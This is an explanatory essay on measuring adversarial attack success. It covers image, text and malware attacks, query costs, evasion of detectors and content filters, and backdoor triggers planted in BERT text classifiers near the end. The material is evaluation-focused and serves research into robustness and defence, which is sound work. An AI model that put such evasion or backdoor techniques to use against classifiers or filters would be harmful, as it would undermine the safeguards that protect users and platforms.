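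Their main example compares two untargeted attacks on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They give the Square Attack a success rate of 92.2% and ZO-ADMM 100%. Comparing only these rates makes ZO-ADMM look much stronger, even though the Square Attack had the harder task of keeping each altered image within an L2 distance of 5. They record this difference by coding the Square Attack as [1, 0, 1] and ZO-ADMM as [1, 0, 0].

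The argument is sound, but the example is more complicated in the original papers. Zhao and colleagues tested two versions of ZO-ADMM. The version that uses the model's probabilities, as the Square Attack does, had a success rate of 98%, which is also the figure in the results table that Mahmood and colleagues compiled. The version that uses only the model's top label had the 100% success rate.

That second version has an unusual advantage because it starts from an image of another class, which already gets a "wrong" label before the search begins. It then moves the image closer to the seed while keeping the wrong label. The idea comes from the Boundary Attack, which *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes as starting with a large perturbation and successively reducing it. Since the label is wrong from the start in attacks of this kind, the final distance from the seed shows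 how well the search worked.

On ImageNet, Zhao and colleagues gave ZO-ADMM an L∞ limit of 0.05 but no L2 limit. Inception v3 takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 values, so moving every value by 0.05 gives an L2 distance of about 26 (0.05 times the square root of 268,203). That is about five times the Square Attack's L2 limit. On MNIST they set the L∞ limit to 1, the full range of a pixel, so it did not restrict the attack.

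*Square Attack* also reports results that allow a closer comparison, on Inception v3 with an L∞ limit of 0.05. The attack succeeded on 99.7% of 1,000 images, and the comparable version of ZO-ADMM succeeded on 98% of 100 images. With the same kind of limit, the Square Attack is slightly ahead instead of well behind. The gap is less than two percentage points, so it is weak evidence that the Square Attack is better.

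The threat vector also doesn't show how large a limit is. P-RGF, another attack in the survey, has the same vector as the Square Attack, [1, 0, 1]. P-RGF has a higher success rate on Inception v3, 98.1% against 92.2%, but its L2 limit was about 16.43, more than three times the Square Attack's. Mahmood and colleagues say that a full description needs the type of distance and the value of each limit, but a reader who checks only the vector could still draw the wrong conclusion from the success rates.

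### What 100% is good for

Carlini and colleagues recommend that anyone evaluating a defence check their code by running an attack with no limit on how much it can change an image and confirming that it reaches a 100% success rate. If it doesn't, they are applying the attack incorrectly, because images that the model gets wrong certainly exist.

This check can only expose bad attacks. An unbounded attack that stalls at 60% has a fault or has not run for long enough. Every working attack should reach 100% without a bound, including one that replaces each digit with a different digit. DAEGEN's 1.0 on MNIST is therefore good evidence that the tool works, but not that it works better than DLFuzz.

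Carlini and colleagues also suggest how to make the success rate of an unbounded attack informative. The researcher chooses a distance, states it, and counts every altered image beyond it as a failure. Matos Júnior and colleagues could have done this without rerunning anything, because they had the distance for every image.

### When reliability is what the user needs

Software testers often want a tool that finds a failing input every time, which is a good argument for DAEGEN. Suppose a team has 1,000 road scenes and wants at least one failing input for each, so that it can look for the cause. At the rate in the table, DeepXplore blackout would find none for about 930 of them. If the team doesn't much care how small the changes are, as long as the scene is still recognisable, a tool that always succeeds is better for it than one that makes smaller changes but succeeds on only a few scenes.

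The averages in the table are also a little unfair to DAEGEN. They cover only the altered images each tool produced, so DAEGEN's average includes difficult seeds on which the other tools failed.

A higher success rate is also a real merit when every attack has the same limits. *Square Attack* compares three attacks on 1,000 images with an L2 limit of 5 and a query limit of 10,000. It reports failure rates on Inception v3 of 7.1% for the Square Attack, 9.8% for Bandits and 35.5% for a version of SimBA. Because the limits were the same, SimBA's extra failures show a weaker search. Someone who used only that version of SimBA would have badly overestimated the model's robustness.

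Matos Júnior and colleagues published distances, times and query counts next to the DSR, and they say openly that three of the MNIST alternatives made smaller changes than DAEGEN. A careful reader can correct the claim of overall superiority from their tables alone.

But they still treat the DSR as the number to improve, and write that future work will focus on raising it to 100%. DAEGEN already scores 1.0 on half of the ImageNet model pairs and at least 0.977 on the rest. Raising the query limit above 10,000 would probably close much of the remaining gap, even if the tool itself didn't improve.

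## How much was the input changed?

Two attacks with almost the same success rate can change their seeds by very different amounts. Yu, Dong and Chen (2018), in *ASP*, compared three well-known attacks on the MNIST digits:

| Attack | Success rate | Share of pixels changed | Perturbation degree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGM | 92.4% | 71.85% | 20.63% |
| BIM | 99.0% | 63.78% | 13.64% |
| DeepFool | 98.9% | 65.92% | 3.41% |

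The *perturbation degree* is the sum of all the changes to an image's pixels, divided by the sum of its pixel values. BIM has the highest success rate by 0.1 percentage points, but it changed the images four times as much as DeepFool did.

Part of the difference comes from how the attacks work. FGM changes the image in one large step. BIM takes many smaller steps and keeps every pixel within a distance ε of its original value. DeepFool estimates where the nearest boundary between two labels lies, moves the image towards it, and repeats until the label changes. This makes DeepFool a minimum-norm attack, while BIM is a fixed-budget attack whose 13.64% depends partly on the ε that the researchers chose. With a smaller ε, BIM might have succeeded almost as often or much less often. A fairer test would lower ε until BIM's success rate started to fall.

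FGM made the largest changes and had the lowest success rate, so a poor attack can make large changes without using them effectively. Yu and colleagues scored how well each attack concentrated its changes on the 50 pixels that most affect the model's output. DeepFool scored 17.9%, BIM 10.1% and FGM 5.6%.

The perturbation degree also depends on the seed's brightness. The same perturbation has half the degree on an image twice as bright. MNIST digits are mostly black, so even modest changes give a high degree.

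### What DEEPSEC measured

DEEPSEC, a testing platform that Ling and colleagues presented in 2019, re-implemented many attacks and defences so that researchers could compare them. It measured how often each attack caused a misclassification and, using several distances, how much it changed the input. In its tests on MNIST with an L∞ limit of 0.3, the success rate was 30.4% for FGSM (the one-step attack called FGM in the table above) and 82.4% for PGD, a multi-step attack similar to BIM.

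Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, argues that errors in the code account for much of what DEEPSEC found. His own version of FGSM succeeded 66% of the time on DEEPSEC's model, and earlier work had reported 100% for PGD. DEEPSEC's results also had no error bars. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points.

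He also objects that DEEPSEC scored every attack on all the distances, although each attack was designed to keep only one of them small. The three versions of ZO-ADMM show why this is unfair, since each did best on the distance it minimised.

Some of DEEPSEC's limits were also too loose to mean much, such as an L∞ limit of 0.6. A black pixel can then rise to 0.6 and a white one can fall to 0.4, so every pixel can reach any value between 0.4 and 0.6, and an attacker can replace the seed with a low-contrast copy of any other image. Even so, DEEPSEC reported that an attacker on MNIST did worse with a limit of 0.6 than with 0.2, which should not happen.

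Carlini also found that DEEPSEC compared success rates with different denominators. Against one defended model, DEEPSEC reported a success rate of 39% for an attack called LLC and only 16.3% for its multi-step version, ILLC. DEEPSEC had made the images against an undefended model and calculated each rate only over the images that fooled it. LLC had 134 such images out of 1,000, and ILLC had all 1,000. About 52 of LLC's images and 163 of ILLC's therefore fooled the defended model.

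### Why the better tool can have the larger average

The same kind of selection distorts average distances, because researchers usually average only over the seeds on which a tool succeeded.

Suppose tool A succeeds on 60 easy seeds out of 100, with an average L2 distance of 1.0. Tool B succeeds on all 100 seeds. It averages 0.8 on the 60 easy ones and 4.0 on the 40 hard ones, so its overall average is

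(60 × 0.8 + 40 × 4.0) / 100 = 2.08

B makes smaller changes than A on the seeds that both tools solved, and it also solves 40 seeds that A cannot. Those harder seeds raise B's average from 0.8 to 2.08. A results table would show 1.0 for A and 2.08 for B, and a reader would wrongly conclude that B makes changes twice as large.

One remedy is to compare distances only on the seeds that both tools solved, which here gives 0.8 for B and 1.0 for A. This leaves out B's successes on the hard seeds. With many tools, the shared set may also shrink to a few very easy seeds.

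Another remedy is to count each failure as an infinite distance and report the median over all 100 seeds. If every distance equals the average of its group, the medians are again 0.8 for B and 1.0 for A. The median still doesn't show how much B changed the hard seeds. It is also infinite for any tool that fails on more than half the seeds, as DeepXplore light did on the driving images.

Selection could explain the whole gap between DAEGEN and SimBA on ImageNet only if DAEGEN made very large changes to the seeds that SimBA failed to solve. Those changes would have to average about 13.6 for DAEGEN's average on the other seeds to match SimBA's 3.147.

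### The same distance can look different

Even a fair comparison of distances may not show which changes people would notice. An L2 distance of 3 on an MNIST digit, spread evenly over its 784 pixels, changes each pixel by 3/28, or about 0.107. That is about 27 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, which is easy to see. The same distance, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour photograph, changes each value by about 0.008, or two steps, which is very faint.

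An attack can also concentrate the change in a few pixels. Turning nine pixels of a digit from black to white gives an L2 distance of 3. Turning three pixels of the colour photograph from black to white gives the same distance, because each colour pixel has three values. The photograph would then have three white specks instead of faint noise all over.

Distances also exaggerate some changes that people hardly notice. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation or shift, which is almost invisible but can produce a large distance. An extreme case is a 28-by-28 image of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. Moving the stripes sideways by one pixel reverses every pixel and gives an L2 distance of 28, the largest possible, although the picture looks much the same. Conversely, removing a few important edges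 can change what people see while producing only a small distance.

### Metrics that imitate human vision

Researchers have therefore turned to measures designed to imitate human vision. *SSIM* compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images, and reaches 1 (or 100, on the scale used below) when they are identical. *LPIPS* passes both images through a neural network and measures how much the network's activations differ, so a lower score is better. *FID* also uses a network, but it compares a set of altered images with a set of real ones. A lower FID is better, though it doesn't show whether any particular image looks altered.

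A recent example is Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, who report all three measures beside the success rate. Their attack blends the images produced by older attacks, and chooses the weights that best fool the model while keeping SSIM high. On a robust classifier for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, they compare it with two earlier attacks:

| Attack | Average success rate | SSIM |
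| --- | --- | --- |
| DASH | 99.77% | 94.43 |
| AdvAD | 79.14% | 83.18 |
| DiffAttack | 77.24% | 91.16 |

DASH has the best success rate and the best SSIM. AdvAD's success rate is 1.9 percentage points higher than DiffAttack's, but its SSIM is 8 points lower, so someone who wants the changes to be hard to see might well prefer DiffAttack.

DASH has an advantage on SSIM because its search rewards a high score on that measure. Its lead may be smaller to a human eye. Nafi and colleagues note that researchers cannot strictly clip an image to a chosen SSIM as they can to a chosen pixel distance. Still, a researcher could set a minimum SSIM after running the attacks and count every image below it as a failure, which would put the attacks under a common limit.

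The measures can also disagree. The supplement to *DASH* compares black-box attacks on an ordinary classifier, ResNet-18, using small photographs from CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Success rate | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DASH | 97.79% | 95.85 | 0.0107 | 30.10 |
| Sign Flip | 95.27% | 93.88 | 0.0025 | 57.58 |
| RayS | 94.80% | 94.81 | 0.0109 | 30.09 |
| Square Attack | 89.16% | 95.19 | 0.0160 | 34.45 |
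| Sign Hunter | 85.00% | 94.81 | 0.0175 | 34.35 |

Sign Flip and RayS have nearly the same success rate. Sign Flip has the best LPIPS score of the five attacks but the worst SSIM and the worst FID. A paper that reported only one of these measures could present Sign Flip as either the least or the most visible attack in the table.

### Can an attack fool the metric too?

LPIPS relies on a neural network, so an image made to fool a classifier may also distort its LPIPS score. The German organisation appliedAI tested this with attacks on VGG-16. For comparison, it took the perturbations made for some photographs and added them to others. The resulting images contained similar noise, but VGG-16 misclassified only 7.2% of them, against 99% of the real adversarial examples.

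When LPIPS itself used VGG-16, it tended to score the adversarial examples higher than the comparison images, although the two looked alike. When it used AlexNet instead, the difference almost disappeared for PGD but remained for attacks that limit how much brightness they move around the image rather than how much they change each pixel. The article concludes that LPIPS is unsuitable for comparing attacks and that researchers still need to survey people.

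*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that LPIPS distance matched well with how visible several kinds of attack were to human participants. The paper computed LPIPS with AlexNet, the network that PGD barely disturbed in appliedAI's test. LPIPS is probably most useful when it runs on a network unlike the one under attack, and least useful when it runs on the same network.

Adding more measures doesn't solve the problem either. *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense* (Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli) ran 12 attacks in many configurations and computed 12 distance and image-quality measures for each altered image. The aim was to group attacks that change images in similar ways and have similar success and detection rates. A few closely related attacks grouped together, but many did not fit into any group.

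### Asking people

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural experiment that tested which measures match the point at which people can just notice a difference. None of the pixel distances, SSIM or distances between network activations matched it. The L3 norm, which uses cubes where L2 uses squares, came closest, but its results still varied considerably.

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), the largest test with people, studied "unrestricted" attacks, which have no pixel-distance limit and may, for example, recolour a wall. Such attacks are supposed to look natural, but many of the papers that introduced them either did not check image quality or used only automatic measures. In the study, 346 people rated how modified images looked. An attack counted as imperceptible if the average rating of its images was within 0.2 points of the average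 for real photographs.

All six attacks failed. Three changed colours and three used *diffusion models*, a kind of image generator. AdvAD and DiffAttack also use diffusion models, so their SSIM scores are not good evidence that people wouldn't notice the changes.

Human ratings also allow a better comparison, a plot of success rate against how often people spot the altered images. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* made such a plot, but it tested each attack on a classifier trained to resist that attack, so the plot compares attacks on different classifiers.

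### Text has no pixel distance

Any two different sentences are visibly different, so text has no equivalent of an invisible change. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) instead lists conditions that an altered text may have to meet. The text may need to keep its meaning, remain grammatical, stay close to the original spelling, or look unmodified to a reader.

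TextFooler and GeneticAttack replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. In one example, a review that called a film "riveting" and "romantic" became one that called it "baffling" and "sappy". The classifier changed its label from positive to negative, which seems reasonable because the new words changed the review's meaning.

Morris and colleagues asked people whether the altered texts kept their meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the 4 that the researchers had proposed as a minimum. They then ran TextFooler again with a grammar checker and much stricter limits on how far a new word or sentence could differ from the old one. The target was BERT, a language model from Google, trained here to classify reviews:

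| Reviews | Success with the original limits | Success with the stricter limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Movie Review | 86.6% | 10.6% |

With the stricter limits, the average rating for meaning rose to about 4. People's accuracy at telling altered texts from real ones fell from 69.2% to 58.8% (guessing would give 50%). The limits on meaning caused most of the fall in success rate. Removing the grammar checker raised the success rate on the Movie Review data only from 10.6% to 11.6%, while removing the limit on word similarity raised it to 52.9%.

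The low figures are also inexact measures of valid success, because automatic limits this strict probably reject some changes that a reader would accept. But the original figures clearly included many texts whose meaning had changed.

The limits also affected which attack looked better. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but TextFooler had looser limits, so the higher rate was not evidence of a better search. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same limits, GeneticAttack's succeeded more often, by 95.0% to 91.1% with the loose limits and by 12.0% to 10.6% with the strict ones. The gap with the strict limits is small enough to be chance, and GeneticAttack needed far more queries.

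### An altered program must still work

Attacks on malware detectors face a stricter condition than attacks on image classifiers because the altered program must still work, or evading the detector achieves nothing. Changing any pixel of a picture still leaves a picture, but *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) points out that changing one byte of a program can make it crash or behave differently.

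*MAB-Malware* (2020) tested whether malware still worked after being changed by an earlier framework. It altered 50 samples and ran them in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer that records what a program does. It reports that most of the framework's types of change made 63.24% of the altered samples lose their original function.

A loss of that size can make a high success rate misleading. Suppose 90% of an attack's altered programs get past a detector, but only 37% of all the altered programs still work. Then between 27% and 37% do both, depending on how much the two groups overlap. A paper that reported only the 90% would overstate the attack's success by a factor of at least 2.4.

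Checking whether a program still works is difficult too. Some malware behaves differently when it detects a sandbox, so *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) tested its changes on harmless programs and counted a change as a failure if the altered file would not run. Programs can also behave differently from one run to the next. *Tarallo* (2025) ran the original and altered malware several times and found the same behaviour in 89% of cases. Some of the remaining 11% may be ordinary variation between runs, which testers could not distinguish from real damage by running each program only once.

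## What did the success cost, and would it be detected?

An error found in 50 queries raises the success rate as much as one found in 50,000, but on a commercial service the second costs more money. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019), which introduced SimBA, reports that Google charged $1.50 for every 1,000 images sent to its image-recognition service. At that rate, some of SimBA's rivals could have cost up to $150 to attack a single image, the price of 100,000 queries.

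Attacks also take time on the attacker's own computer, and this time is not proportional to the number of queries. In the ImageNet experiments from *Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique*, SimBA averaged 1.3 times as many queries as TREMBA but ran for 2.2 times as long (7 hours 22 minutes against 3 hours 22 minutes). DAEGEN ran for just over 10 hours.

Attacks also differ in the access they need. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) sort attacks by what the attacker needs, such as the ability to query the model, the level of detail in its outputs, and data similar to its training data. With a limit of 10,000 queries, they report that the best attack that sees only the predicted label succeeds 20% of the time, while attacks that see every class's probability almost always succeed.

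Some attacks also need preparation. An attacker may first train a *substitute model*, a local imitation of the target. *Prior Convictions* (2018) points out that this approach looks better as the number of inputs grows, because the attacker trains the substitute only once. Suya and colleagues mention a method of copying a small image classifier that takes at least 4 million queries. That adds 4,000 queries per image for an attack on 1,000 images, but only 40 per image for an attack on 100,000. DAEGEN also requires preparation that is easy to overlook, since someone who wants to test one model must train or download a second one.

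### Equal iterations are not equal effort

In a *transfer attack*, the attacker alters images to fool local models and then sends the altered images to the target. Researchers usually compare such attacks after the same number of *iterations*, or rounds of the search, often 10 for untargeted attacks. But a round can take much longer in one attack than in another.

Suya and colleagues instead gave each attack 30 minutes per batch of five images. MIDI-FGSM and SMI-FGSM are both refinements of BIM, the multi-step attack from the previous section. MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM after 100 iterations, but it ran nearly twice as fast and did better after equal time. Its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran long enough, so stopping at the usual point would have made it look like a poor attack.

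Running time is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on the hardware and the quality of the code. Suya and colleagues ran one experiment at a time on the same machine, which controls for differences in hardware but not in code.

Comparing attacks by query count is also unfair if one attack has resources that another lacks. ODS-RGF, a query-based attack that uses local models to guide its search, had beaten the Square Attack, which uses none. Suya and colleagues reran the comparison with four local models available to every attack. They also built a simple hybrid that first tries images made on the local models, then runs the Square Attack on those that fail.

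| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Square Attack | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | 100% | 117 |

The hybrid needs less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF. ODS-RGF's advantage over the Square Attack is therefore weak evidence that its search is better, since an older attack gains much more from the same local models. The count of 117 queries excludes the computing time spent on those models, so the hybrid's advantage in total effort is probably smaller.

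Which attack is more efficient can also depend on whether the attacker is short of queries or time. Suya and colleagues compared two attacks that use only the model's top label. BayesOpt, which uses a lot of computation to choose each query, succeeded more often when queries were few. Given the same running time, however, RayS succeeded far more often; it chooses its queries quickly.

### Cost per success

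Average query counts often cover only the successes. This hides what the attacker spent on the other seeds, and it can reverse a ranking.

Suppose tool A succeeds on 60 of 100 seeds, using 500 queries on each, and spends 10,000 on each of its 40 failures. Tool B succeeds on 99 seeds, using 950 queries on each, and spends 10,000 on its one failure. A looks almost twice as efficient if we count only the successes. If p is the success rate, the full cost is

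queries per success = (average for a success) + ((1 − p) / p) × (average for a failure)

This gives about 7,170 queries per success for A and 1,050 for B, which cost $10.75 and $1.58 at Google's price above. Counting the failures favours the reliable tool here, which is a better argument for DAEGEN than its near-perfect DSR alone.

The result depends heavily on the query limit, though. If all of A's successes took fewer than 1,000 queries, the attacker could give up on each seed at that point, and A's average would fall to about 1,170 queries per success. B would probably lose many successes at that limit, since its successes average 950 queries. A plot of success rate against the number of queries shows the effect of every limit, and Guo and colleagues provide one.

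They also found that a few images take far more queries than the rest, so they consider the median more representative than the mean. But the median barely reflects failures. In targeted attacks, a version of SimBA that uses only smooth patterns needed a median of 4,854 queries, against 7,038 for the ordinary version. However, it still had not succeeded on about 2.5% of the images after 60,000 queries, while the ordinary version succeeded on all of them. Those failures alone add about 1,500 queries to the mean.

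Researchers sometimes compare queries only on seeds that a weaker attack also solved, as in the earlier example with distances. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) does this for a new attack on a robust classifier. The new attack had a success rate about 10% higher than Bandits and used 33% fewer queries on average. On the images that the weakest attack tested also solved, it used 53% fewer queries than Bandits. The plain average understated the new attack's advantage, presumably because the new attack also solved harder images.

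### What does SimBA's average of 559 queries include?

SimBA's DSR of 0.731 on ImageNet means that 26.9% of cases counted as failures. If each failure had used the full 10,000 queries, the average number of queries would be at least 2,690, but the published average is 559. So either many of the failures ended early, or the average excludes them.

A failed run can end early because SimBA stops once it fools its target, and the DSR counts a failure if the second model then makes the same mistake. If the average covers every run, at most 5.6% of the runs can have reached the limit, since 5.6% of 10,000 is already 560. SimBA must then have fooled its target without causing a disagreement in at least 21% of all runs. That seems a lot for an attack that does not aim for transfer, so I guess the average leaves out at least some failures.

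Whether the published averages cover every run or only successes matters for the comparison with DAEGEN, so the table gives the number of queries per disagreement under both assumptions. The second also assumes that every failure used 10,000 queries.

| Tool | Average covers every run | Failures left out, 10,000 queries each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TREMBA | 551 | 3,428 |
| SimBA | 765 | 4,239 |
| DAEGEN | 957 | 1,030 |

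DAEGEN uses the most queries of any tool under one assumption and by far the fewest under the other. The true figure could lie in between, because the paper does not say which runs the averages cover. It also does not say whether sending an image to both models counts as one query or two. If it counts as one, DAEGEN makes twice as many model calls as the reported query count.

### Success under detection

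Many systems can reject a suspicious input, so an altered image may fool the classifier and still achieve nothing. Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, account for this with the *attack success rate under detection* (ASRD), the share of all inputs on which the attack succeeds and the detector misses it:

ASRD = ASR × (share of successful attacks that the detector misses)

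If an attack always succeeds and the detector misses 5% of its successes, its ASRD is 5%. If another attack succeeds 70% of the time and the detector misses 60% of its successes, its ASRD is 42%. The second attack has a much lower ordinary success rate but succeeds undetected more than eight times as often.

Lorenz and colleagues tested AutoAttack, the sequence of attacks behind the RobustBench leaderboard, on CIFAR-10 photographs. Their detector breaks an image into frequencies, from broad patches of brightness to fine grain, and a simple classifier learns which frequencies indicate that an image has been altered.

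| L∞ limit | Success rate | Missed by the detector | ASRD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8/255 | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 2/255 | 93.1% | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| 1/255 | 49.6% | 22.7% | 11.3% |
| 0.5/255 | 12.3% | 46.7% | 5.8% |

At 8/255, the usual limit in research papers, the attack always fools the classifier but never gets past the detector. Against this detector, an attacker would do best with a limit of 1/255, even though the attack then fools the classifier half as often.

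The ASRD doesn't count false alarms, so a useless detector that flagged every image would reduce any attack's ASRD to zero. Lorenz and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine the share of altered images that the detector caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. If half of the test images were unaltered, these scores imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 4% of unaltered images in the 8/255 test and about 41% in the 1/255 test. A 41% false alarm rate is too high for most systems, so a practical detector would have to let more of the faint attacks through.

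Detection can also distinguish between attacks with equal success rates. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues, 2022) compared AutoAttack with two minimum-norm attacks, DeepFool and the attack by Carlini and Wagner. All three had a success rate of 100% on CIFAR-10. With detectors that use only the image, AutoAttack's ASRD was 0% or 7%, depending on the classifier used in the detector. DeepFool's was 53% or 55%, and the Carlini and Wagner attack's was 43% or 54%. The gap is partly due to the size of the changes, since AutoAttack had a limit of 8/255 while the other two looked for the smallest change that worked. But Lorenz and colleagues report that AutoAttack still did worse than other attacks when they tuned its limit.

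### What if the attacker knows about the detector?

An ASRD describes one attack against one detector, and the attacker may be able to change the attack. In both papers, Lorenz and colleagues trained their detectors on images from the same attacks the detectors then had to catch. They did not test an attacker who knew about the detector and searched for images that fooled both it and the classifier. The near-zero figures for AutoAttack could therefore rise once someone designs an attack for the detector, as the 0.5% for defensive distillation did.

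I think the ASRD is still useful for ranking unmodified attacks, because someone who runs AutoAttack as downloaded would succeed against that detector at roughly that rate. It is much weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could do. To measure that, a researcher would have to adapt each attack to the detector and report the new success rate, along with any extra queries or larger changes the attack needed.

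### Queries that raise an alarm

A black-box attack can also give itself away before it succeeds. Suppose someone wants to get a banned image past a social network's filter. Each time the filter recognises a version of the image as banned, the network may slow down or suspend the account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, call such queries *flagged*, and write the cost of an attack as

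cost = (all queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × extra cost of a flag)

The base cost is usually tiny, while a flag can cost the attacker an account. To see how many flags existing attacks would raise, they ran several attacks that see only the winning label on an ImageNet classifier, and treated the seed's original label as the flagged one. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reach a median L2 distance of 10:

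| Attack | Flagged queries | All queries | Share flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HopSkipJump | 953 | 1,752 | 54% |
| Sign-OPT | 1,528 | 2,873 | 53% |
| Boundary Attack | 3,843 | 4,555 | 84% |
| OPT | 4,975 | 9,731 | 51% |

The attacks rank in the same order by total queries and by flagged queries, but the gaps between them differ. OPT makes more than twice as many queries as the Boundary Attack, but only 1.3 times as many are flagged.

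Attacks like SimBA would have a higher share of flagged queries. SimBA stops at the first wrong label, so every query before the last one still gets the original label. Against a filter, a successful attack that took 559 queries would raise 558 flags.

Debenedetti and colleagues then redesigned existing attacks to avoid flags, and reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. This is direct evidence that attackers can adapt once they count flagged queries instead of all queries. Some of the redesigned attacks needed far more unflagged queries, however. Their version of HopSkipJump raised 1.5 to 1.8 times fewer flags but needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries. They estimate that their L2 attacks of this kind make sense only if a flag costs roughly 1,000 times as much as an ordinary query.

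Two later papers criticise the result. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are more than enough to alert a defender. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that the redesigned attacks can make millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, which is also expensive. Both objections seem right, and how much each matters depends on the system under attack. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting both counts, so that readers can calculate the total cost using their own prices for each kind of query.

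## Which inputs are counted, and is the difference larger than chance?

An attack's success rate depends on whether it counts inputs that the model gets wrong before any attack. If a model misclassifies 20 of 100 inputs, and an attack then fools it on 40 of the other 80, the rate is 60% over all inputs and 50% over those the model first classified correctly.

Papers often count only seeds that the model classified correctly, but Carlini and colleagues note that this varies. Some papers count any altered input that gets a different label from its seed. If the attack above also changed the label on 12 of the 20 inputs that the model had misclassified, this rule would give a third rate, 52%. Some of those 12 changes might correct the model's label, yet they would still count as successes for the attack. DLFuzz, one of the tools compared with DAEGEN, uses this rule.

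For two attacks on the same model and the same inputs, the choice between the first two rates doesn't affect the ranking. Let e be the model's error rate on unaltered inputs and r the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack fools. As long as the original errors remain errors,

rate over all inputs = e + (1 − e) × r

so the attack with the higher r also has the higher overall rate. The gap does shrink, though. With e at 20%, a lead of ten points in r becomes a lead of eight.

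When two attacks are tested on different models, their ranking can depend on which inputs are counted. Suppose the second attack is tested on a model that misclassifies only 5 of 100 inputs, and fools it on 53 of the other 95. Its success rate is 58% over all inputs and about 56% over those first classified correctly. The first attack leads by 2 points over all inputs but trails by about 6 over the correctly classified ones. Carlini and colleagues tell researchers who propose a defence to report the model's clean accuracy. Reporting it would also help in papers about attacks, because readers could use it to convert one rate into the other.

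The success rate of a targeted attack should also exclude inputs that already belong to the target class. *BITE* (2022) does this for a *backdoor attack*, in which the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model gives a chosen label whenever an input contains a certain *trigger*. The paper counts only test texts whose true label is not the target. Without that rule, if half of a set of film reviews were positive and "positive" was the target, a backdoor that did nothing could score 50%, and one that worked on 40% of the negative reviews could score 70%.

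### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

The success rate with no attack is the *baseline rate*. In *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* (2024), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, Fenaux and Kerschbaum call the plain success rate deceiving because it rewards attacks on models that already perform poorly. They propose a *relative performance score*:

score = (error rate under attack)² − (error rate on unaltered images)²

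The score ranges from −1 to 1 and is negative when the attack does worse than leaving the images alone. For example, the LGV attack had a success rate of 45.4% on Inception v3. According to figures from another paper, that model misclassifies 23.8% of unaltered images, which is more than half of LGV's rate, so LGV's score is only 0.149.

The choice of correction matters when the baselines differ. The table uses two results from the survey, one for ACG on a ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks and one for ATA on an ordinary DenseNet-121. The third and fourth rows are calculated from the first two, the fourth on the assumption that the original errors remain errors.

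| Measure | ACG | ATA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate | 69.6% | 64.2% |
| Error rate without an attack | 37.4% | 25.8% |
| Difference | 32.1 points | 38.4 points |
| Share of correctly classified images fooled | 51.4% | 51.7% |
| Relative performance score | 0.344 | 0.345 |

ACG leads ATA by 5 points on the plain rate but trails by 6 on the difference, and the last two rows are practically ties. None of this shows which attack is better, because ACG had full access to its target, ATA did not, and their limits on the size of the change differed. ATA's baseline also comes from a paper about another attack.

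Fenaux and Kerschbaum's score squares the error rates, which brings back some of the advantage for attacks on weaker models, although they believe it is fairer than simply subtracting the baseline. An attack that raises the error rate from 20% to 60% scores 0.32, while one that raises it from 50% to 90% scores 0.56, even though both add 40 percentage points. An attack that fools half of the correctly classified images scores 0.25 on a model that otherwise never errs and 0.32 on one that already errs 20% of the time. The share of correctly classified images fooled is 50% in both cases and is easier to interpret.

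### A clean model as the baseline

For backdoors, the natural baseline is a model that nobody has tampered with. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, trained one model on tampered data and another on clean data, then tested both on the same texts containing the trigger. They subtract the clean model's rate from the tampered model's and call the result the *attack success rate difference*. (They abbreviate it to ASRD, but it has nothing to do with the success rate under detection from the previous section.)

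They applied this to two attacks whose triggers are hard to spot. StyAtk rewrites a text in a certain style, such as that of the Bible, and SynAtk gives it a certain sentence structure. BadNet stands for the older kind of attack, which inserts fixed words or sentences. These are the results for BERT on SST-2, a collection of film reviews:

| Attack | Tampered model | Clean model | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
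| BadNet | 100% | 8.9% | 91.1 points |
| SynAtk | 98.2% | 25.5% | 72.7 points |
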